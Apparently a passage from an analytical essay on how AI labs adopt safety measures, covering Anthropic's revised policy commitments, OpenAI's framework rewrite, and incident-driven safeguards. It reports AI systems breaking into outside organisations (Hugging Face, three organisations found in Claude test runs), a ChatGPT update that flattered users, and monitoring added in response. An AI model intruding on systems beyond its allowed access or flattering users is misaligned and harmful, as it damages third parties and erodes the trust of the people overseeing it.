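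Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. For instance, it will keep filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and these will be at least as robust as its first generation of filters. For more dangerous capabilities, it recommends stricter measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks its rivals pose, it must publish its comparison with them and get approval from both its board and the trust that oversees its mission. This makes its reasoning easier to challenge than it was under the old clause, although outsiders will see only the unredacted parts.

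An appendix contains three commitments that push the other way:

- If Anthropic has a model capable of automating AI research and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their overall safety and delay until it can.
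- If a rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at comparable or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result. It won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic's commitment for when it leads resembles the equilibrium in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader uses its lead to take more safety precautions. Its commitment for when rivals have strong safety measures nearly reverses the older clauses, because it makes rivals' caution a reason for Anthropic to be more cautious. But that commitment requires evidence about every competitor, so one secretive or reckless lab is enough to prevent it from applying.

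The commitment on better safeguards is the closest thing to a written rule for adopting a shared safety technique. It would cover a rival's cheap filter or improved training method. But it doesn't mention lost points, which a lab could count as part of the cost. Anthropic could then still refuse the techniques that create the dilemma in the basic game, especially if it had more to lose in rank than the rival that had already adopted them.

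OpenAI also announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 version, which contains the clause about rivals.

Anthropic has slowed down by choice even after dropping a pledge to pause. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models. Under Gan's assumptions about a race for a prize, a six-week delay would hurt a lab's odds about as much as losing 18 points. Anthropic acted without waiting for rivals, and the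 delay is a real sacrifice if those assumptions are anywhere near right. Rivals' responses will be a fairer test of a race to the top than the spread of frameworks was.

### Why labs adopted what they did

If rank were the main influence, methods that raise scores or have few drawbacks should spread fastest. Human feedback and AI feedback fit that prediction. Frameworks don't fit it as well, because publishing one doesn't lower a lab's score, yet Meta still took 17 months. The text watermark barely affected quality, but OpenAI held it back. Labs have also adopted expensive safeguards quickly when they had another reason to.

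Labs often adopt safeguards because of incidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within four weeks it had announced stronger monitoring, which adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI attributed the urgency to the breach and to evidence that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which did not mention rivals' safeguards as a reason.

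The practice of disclosing incidents seemed to spread that summer. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August, and Google on 18 September, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google made its announcement after The Wall Street Journal asked about events in May. Labs may have followed one another's example, but each also had reason to fear that someone else would reveal its incidents first.

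Customer complaints can lead labs to make the same fixes without copying one another. When users complained in April 2025 that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI withdrew it within days. A rival with the same fault would have had the same reason to fix it. Customer pressure is much less effective for hidden weaknesses that matter only when a criminal finds them.

Staff carry methods between labs, as Amodei did with human feedback, and recruits can also put pressure on the labs they reject. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He writes that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for safety to raise n even when customers don't pay for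 it. But Amodei heads the company that benefits from this account, and he doesn't name the practices or the other companies.

Amodei also argues that a race to the top works better when the leading company starts it, because other companies feel more pressure to match the leader. The leader may have the most influence, but if the winner takes all, a leader with a narrow margin also has the most to lose by going first. A lower-ranked lab would risk less by going first, but its example would have less influence.

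Government pressure can also make a practice look more widely adopted than it is. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Later that month, rival labs agreed to outside audits in the White House Accord. The practice appeared to spread within a month, but the accord doesn't promise the same access.

None of the six cases in the table clearly shows a lab accepting a large drop in its scores to adopt a rival's technique when neither government pressure nor a danger in its own models prompted it. This is weaker evidence against a race to the top than it may appear, because labs announce the safeguards they adopt but rarely the ones they considered and rejected, and they may not reveal how a technique affected their scores. FAR.AI found that two leading models remained open to attacks that take few resources, even though rivals already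 ran defences against such attacks. This suggests that labs often quietly refuse safeguards or neglect them, but it does not establish which happened here or whether fear of losing rank played a part.
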